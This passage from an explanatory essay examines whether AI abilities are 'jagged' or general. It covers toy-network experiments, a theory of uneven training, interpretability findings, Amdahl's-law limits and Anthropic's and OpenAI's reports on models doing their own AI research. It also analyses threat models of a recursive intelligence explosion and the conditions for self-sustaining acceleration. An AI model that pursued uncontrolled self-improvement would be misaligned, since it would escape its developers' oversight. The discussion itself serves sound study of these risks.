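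The experiment shows that a very high score doesn't guarantee a general skill, even within one puzzle. It is weaker evidence about large models, which learn from far more varied data. It also doesn't show that jaggedness is hard to remove, because a trainer who noticed the gap could add easy boards to the training.

The October 2026 paper *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* examines how a network learns a simple skill that a harder one depends on. Its author, Ioannis Tsiokos, trained small networks on an invented game. In each round the network receives four weights, each placed in one of five slots. A hidden switch turns on if the total weight in slot 1 is high, turns off if it is low, and otherwise stays as it was. The switch determines the odds for the next round, which the network has to predict.

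The simple skill is adding up the weights in each slot, and the harder one is predicting the odds. Tsiokos rewarded only the predictions, then tested whether a simple classifier could read the five totals from the network's internal state. The classifier read the slot 1 total with 97% to 98% accuracy, but the other totals with only 5% to 10%. The network had kept the total that the prediction needed in a much more readable form than the others.

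The networks' average errors were tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences the predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25. Turning the switch on or off changes the true probability by exactly 0.25, so in the worst cases the network predicted as if the switch were in the wrong position. Many mistakes occurred when the total was close to a cutoff for turning the switch on or off.

When Tsiokos also trained a network on the missing skill, computing the totals, and fed them into the prediction, it misread 1.3 to 17 times fewer boards. Some failures remained even when he supplied perfect totals. A single step of further training on the prediction also made a perfect adder slightly inaccurate, unless he blocked that training from changing the adder.

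These networks are tiny, and Tsiokos says it remains to be tested whether larger systems behave the same way. If they do, training an advanced skill would improve only the parts of basic skills that it uses. For example, a model trained heavily on programming would learn the parts of logic that programming needs but might remain poor at the rest.

### A theory of unevenly allocated training

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a general theory of such patterns. Each training step moves a network's parameters in some direction, and each ability has its own direction in which it would improve fastest. The theory measures how much of the movement goes towards each ability. If most of it goes to a few abilities for a long time, the gains will be uneven. When the amount of training is fixed, giving more of it to one ability leaves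 less for the others, unless the abilities are coupled.

Coupling is the cosine of the angle between two abilities' directions. When training pushes only in the direction of the first ability, the second gains in proportion to

κ = (∇C₁ · ∇C₂)/(|∇C₁| |∇C₂|),

where ∇C₁ and ∇C₂ are the two directions. At κ = 1, a step that improves one ability is also the best possible step for the other. At κ = 0, the other doesn't change, and below 0 it gets worse. For small steps, this expresses the transfer claim as a single number for each pair of abilities. In these terms, the unitary view expects κ to be large for nearly every pair, and the bundle view expects it to be close to 0 for most.

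Two directions picked at random in the parameter space of a billion-parameter network typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so substantial coupling between abilities would not arise by chance. Transfer as large as Huan and colleagues measured therefore suggests that the abilities share parts of the network.

The trade-off in the theory arises partly because Shu and Wei define each ability's share of the training so that the shares always add up to 1. If two abilities had exactly the same direction, each would get a share of one half, although every step would improve both in full. Shu and Wei handle this by treating coupling separately, so how much abilities compete depends on how strongly they are coupled. The theory doesn't specify how strong the coupling is in real models.

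Shu and Wei report no experiments, but they make predictions that researchers could check. One is that enlarging a model while keeping a narrow objective won't remove the unevenness in its abilities. Another is that adding separate objectives for neglected abilities will restore them. Companies are doing roughly this when they build training environments for browsing or office work.

### Shared and separate machinery inside models

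Looking inside a trained network can show whether two abilities share parts. Huan and colleagues compared their mathematics-trained copies with the original model, word by word. When asked to write a resignation email, the copy trained by reinforcement learning ranked likely words differently from the original in 14 places, compared with 158 for the copy trained by imitation. Many of the imitation-trained copy's changes were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a mathematical solution rather than an email.

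Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made small changes to parts of the model that many tasks already used, while imitation made the model apply a mathematician's habits to every kind of task. Mehta and colleagues also changed their model little, since they left its original parameters alone and trained only a small set of additional ones. This fits the idea that such training helps a model use abilities it already has, but small changes could also add new ones.

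Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work looked for shared parts more directly, by following the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same internal features across languages to represent smallness and oppositeness, and language-specific features to produce the word. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

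The researchers also found that the model used separate paths to add two numbers, one to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to get the last digit exactly. The model reused parts of the second path outside explicit arithmetic problems, for example when working out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. The researchers' method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so nobody knows how typical these cases are.

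Shared features make transfer between tasks possible, much as Thomson thought human test scores correlate because the tests draw on some of the same elements. But finding a shared feature in a trained model doesn't show that training on one task would improve the others. In Tsiokos's networks, training on the prediction task damaged a perfect adder that the task relied on. A direct test would train a model on one task, then check whether the features it shares with a second task had changed and whether performance on the second task had changed with them.

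## AI systems doing AI research as a test of the claim

Experiments on transfer involve one model at a time, but testing the self-improvement claim takes a series of models, each of which helps build the next. Such a series now exists because Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors give much of their research to their models. If gains spread as a broad intelligence explosion requires, each model should be better than the last at law and medicine as well as at AI research.

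Public benchmarks can't show how much AI systems speed up AI development, as Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself*. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from inside AI companies, and outsiders can check very little of it.

### The work that AI can't speed up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI can speed up 80 days of the work, such as writing code, but not the other 20, such as deciding what to try. If AI does its part 50 times faster, the 80 days shrink to 1.6 and the project takes 21.6 days. That is 4.6 times faster overall. In general, if AI does a share f of the work s times faster,

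overall speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The table gives the speed-up for several values of f and s.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up (f) | s = 10 | s = 50 | Limit as s grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | none |

At f = 0.8, the project never goes more than 5 times faster, because the 20 days remain however fast the AI does the rest. Making the AI ten times faster, from s = 50 to s = 500, raises the speed-up only from 4.6 to just under 5. Raising f to 0.95 while keeping s at 50 roughly triples the speed-up.

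The share f depends on how broad the AI's abilities are. If a jagged AI programs very well but judges experiments badly, people still have to do the judging, and further progress in programming raises only s. If the bundle view is right, someone has to build the missing skills separately before f can rise. If the unitary view is right, whatever makes the AI a better programmer also makes it a better judge of experiments, so f and s rise together and the speed-up can become very large.

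But f can also stay below 1 for reasons unrelated to ability. Training runs take time, chips are scarce, and managers have to approve work. A perfectly general mind would face the same delays, so a modest speed-up is not in itself evidence for the bundle view.

Anthropic has already run into this problem. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human code review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Review also takes longer as the amount of code grows. Suppose the 20 days in the example were all review, and the agents wrote twice as much code as people would have for the same result. Review would take 40 days, and the project would go only about 2.3 times faster.

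The formula can also underestimate the gains, since people change how they work when part of it becomes easy. A researcher who can test twenty ideas overnight doesn't need to choose between them as carefully. This helps most with small experiments, because twenty full-sized training runs would cost too much.

The Decoder describes a future that Anthropic considers possible, in which humans still set the direction but a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000. By the formula, a hundredfold gain requires f to be above 0.99, so the AI would have to take over nearly every kind of work in the company.

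### Whether skill at research is enough

A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that an AI doesn't need to know any law or medicine to improve AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by separating a narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from a broad one, which produces value in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only the narrow capability feeds back into better algorithms, so the paper's condition for progress that speeds itself up doesn't include the broad capability.

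This reply seems right but incomplete. A system that was good only at AI research could keep improving its successors' research ability. Whether the successors also got better at law would depend on how much the better algorithms helped with law.

AI systems that do AI research might contribute a great deal, because a better training process can improve many abilities at once. For example, a system that worked only on efficiency and halved the computing power needed for training would let its company use the same computing power to train the equivalent of a model twice as large on the same text.

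Cunningham and colleagues point out that this could fail if the data for training broad abilities runs short. Suppose training efficiency doubles three times, with each doubling arriving sooner than the last. Each one adds 4 points to a programming score, but the gains in law shrink as good legal examples run out.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months |
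| Gain in programming | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Gain in law | 4 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| Programming points per month | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Law points per month | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Progress speeds up in programming and slows down in law, although both depend on the same algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and they expect it in subjects where a computer can check the answer, such as software, games and mathematics. They also allow that a narrow system might discover something like a much more efficient way to learn from few examples, which would quickly broaden the gains.

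The more basic objection is that AI research may not be a narrow skill. Epoch AI divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating them. Deciding which question matters and recognising that an exciting result comes from a faulty test are both very different from writing code. An AI that could do all six phases as well as a good researcher would have much of what people mean by general ability. One that could do only some of them would leave f below 1.

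An AI might still make progress on the parts of research it can do, but Cunningham and colleagues show why this progress could stop after a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one. If AI cuts that process to 5 units, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Even if AI cuts it to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. This is the same arithmetic as before, applied to algorithms instead of people's time. Some algorithms also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, code that already runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

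Some researchers expect AI to help most with work that takes little time and compute to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with work that takes a lot, such as designing a new kind of network. Improvements to a network's design are also the most likely to raise many abilities at once.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own research

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research Claude does. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* says that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", which means it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that full autonomy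 at AL5 would include identifying the problem, deciding what work it needed, and testing and deploying a solution.

In August 2026, Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at the "leads" level, up from less than 1% in February. It rated more than 90% at "collaborates" or above, and none as fully autonomous.

Claude produced these ratings itself. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the rating. The ratings probably need a check by someone outside Anthropic.

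The rise from 1% to 26% in six months may also overstate the improvement, because the scale has discrete levels. If many tasks were just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads", a modest improvement could have moved them all over it at once.

The 26% is not the f in the formula either, since people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and a share of tasks need not equal a share of time. But a rough calculation shows that the overall speedup might be small. Suppose Claude makes the 26% that it leads 50 times faster, the 64% on which it collaborates 1.5 times faster, and the remaining 10% no faster. The whole would then go about 1.9 times faster (1/(0.10 + 0.64/1.5 + 0.26/50)).

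Anthropic's judgement is similar. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace (reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026)). Other figures from the company are higher. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and respondents to a spring staff survey estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.

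These figures can all be accurate because they measure different things. Lines of code are easy to produce, and a fourfold gain on engineering becomes a 1.8-fold gain overall if engineering is 60% of the work. The figures could also be wrong. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research part of Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey was weak evidence because the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. It also said the argument left out how much research could speed up before AI had fully automated it. The August statement about twofold speed addresses this possibility, but it is also the company's own estimate.

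OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

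The agents also need help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of research and found that every category had grown between January and August. One would expect this if a general ability were raising f in every category, but total use of agents also grew enormously during those months, so every category could have grown even if the agents had improved at only one.

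High-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote. This share probably understates how much they contribute to planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool and found a similar division of labour, in which people typically decided what to do and Claude decided how to do it.

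OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck, as the formula implies. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI admits that its computing power also grew a great deal over that period.

### Agents that had to answer open research questions

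If choosing problems and judging results are the bottleneck, tests with a fixed score won't reveal it, because they supply both the problem and the standard for judging the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to avoid this problem. An agent was given the main question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote them then reviewed the agent's paper on each question as they would a conference submission.

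One question was whether researchers can split a language model's "personas" into traits they can control by adjusting the model's parameters. The other was how to detect, without knowing the right answers, that a model for tables of data had become less accurate on new data. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, reviewed the literature and repaired broken machines. People stepped in only over a software bug and the deadline, and to ask the agents to rewrite the papers more clearly. Nine of the eleven colleagues who had predicted how the engineering would go expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

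The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and settled for something weaker. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after 5. The other agent tried a few kinds of detector, and when they failed, it concluded that no detector of the kind it wanted could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

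The agents also made poor use of criticism. Each could ask a second copy of the model to review its paper. These reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and neither started over with a new approach, although both had spent less than half of their budget. Fable 5.2 showed a similar habit in a later experiment by Ethan Mollick.

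This suggests that research ability is uneven. The agents could propose ideas, do the engineering and list a paper's faults, but they were poor at deciding what to do about those faults. It also isn't clear that they could judge research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The study is small. Its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also required the agents to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards reporting negative results. They repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, except that this agent used up its whole budget in just over two days. They couldn't properly test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier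 AI research. Some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, a bias they disclose. Several stronger models have come out since, so the result is better evidence of which parts of research are hard for agents than of what the newest ones can do.

AI judgement looks better in Anthropic's figures. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time at points in real research sessions, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. Both results could be right, because choosing a good next step within a project is easier than noticing that the whole project is a mistake.

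Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that rapid progress in AI may not require open-ended research. Agents have beaten human experts at several tasks scored by a fixed measure, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. If a company can get most of its progress by improving numbers that a computer can check, agents' weakness at choosing research questions will matter less. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress comes from such work.

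### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI now speeds up its own development enough to keep accelerating with no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- The return to research is how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort rises by 1%. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1.
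- The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time algorithms become 2.7 times more efficient. A doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points.
- The effect of capability on research is how much extra research effort each point on the index provides. Nobody has measured this directly.

With the first two values, the third has to be at least 1/6.5, so each point on the index must add about 15% to research effort. To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If the later survey answer of a fourfold gain is right, each point added about 9%, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. Reaching 15% a point would have taken about a ninefold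 gain.

The product of the three numbers is then about 0.6. As with Yudkowsky's k, a value below 1 means the feedback dies out unless people keep adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. If AI had only doubled the speed of research over those 16 points, which is more than Anthropic claimed in August, each point would have added about 4%.

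Unlike k, the product doesn't depend on the scale used for ability, because stretching the Epoch index changes the second and third numbers in opposite directions and leaves their product the same. The condition concerns algorithmic efficiency, which has a real unit, the computing power needed to reach a given level.

The estimate also depends on uncertain growth rates. The yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that efficiency across the whole training process rises tenfold each year. With that figure, and research effort still tripling, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six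 months. If effort grows fivefold each year while efficiency only triples, the threshold rises to about 23%.

The third number is probably rising too, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that several things could make an acceleration fade, including AI skills that are useful only for research, but that there isn't overwhelming evidence for any of them. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

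The pace of growth also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the length of each round shrinks rapidly towards zero. If a new model takes six months to develop, for example, even very large gains would arrive only twice a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential.

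### Whether the successors improved at everything

Anthropic's index and OpenAI's report measure how much of the research AI does. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback, which shows how fast research might go, but they represent capability as a single number. None of them measures whether models built with more AI labour improved evenly across domains.

Two successive Anthropic models show how little can be learned from published scores. According to R&D World, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored 24.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and that Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 52.6%. The standard errors were around 4 points, so luck can't explain the difference. On Artificial Analysis's much broader index, they scored 50 and 53.

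These scores are not enough to conclude that the gains were concentrated in research skills. 28 points on one scale and 3 on another can't be compared directly, and a company announcing a new model naturally mentions the benchmarks on which it improved most. More importantly, Anthropic has not said how much of the work on each model Claude did, so even a clearly uneven gain might reflect what the company's staff had chosen to work on.

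Testing the claim would require knowing how much of the work AI did on each of a series of models, and how each model scored in many subjects, including some the developers had not tried to improve. If self-improvement extends to every subject, scores in the neglected subjects should also rise faster as AI does more of the work. If only research and programming speed up, self-improvement is limited to those skills. Growth in computing power alone could also speed up progress in the neglected subjects, so the test would have to compare models trained with similar amounts of computing power.

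A company could separate the effects more cleanly with an experiment. It could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, give all of them the same computing power, and use each group's improvements to train a separate small model. Comparing the two small models on subjects that neither group had worked on would show whether AI systems that are better at research help build models that are better in general. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies for randomised trials of how much stronger models help researchers. Those trials would measure only the researchers' productivity, but it would cost little more to also test the small models on subjects such as law and medicine.
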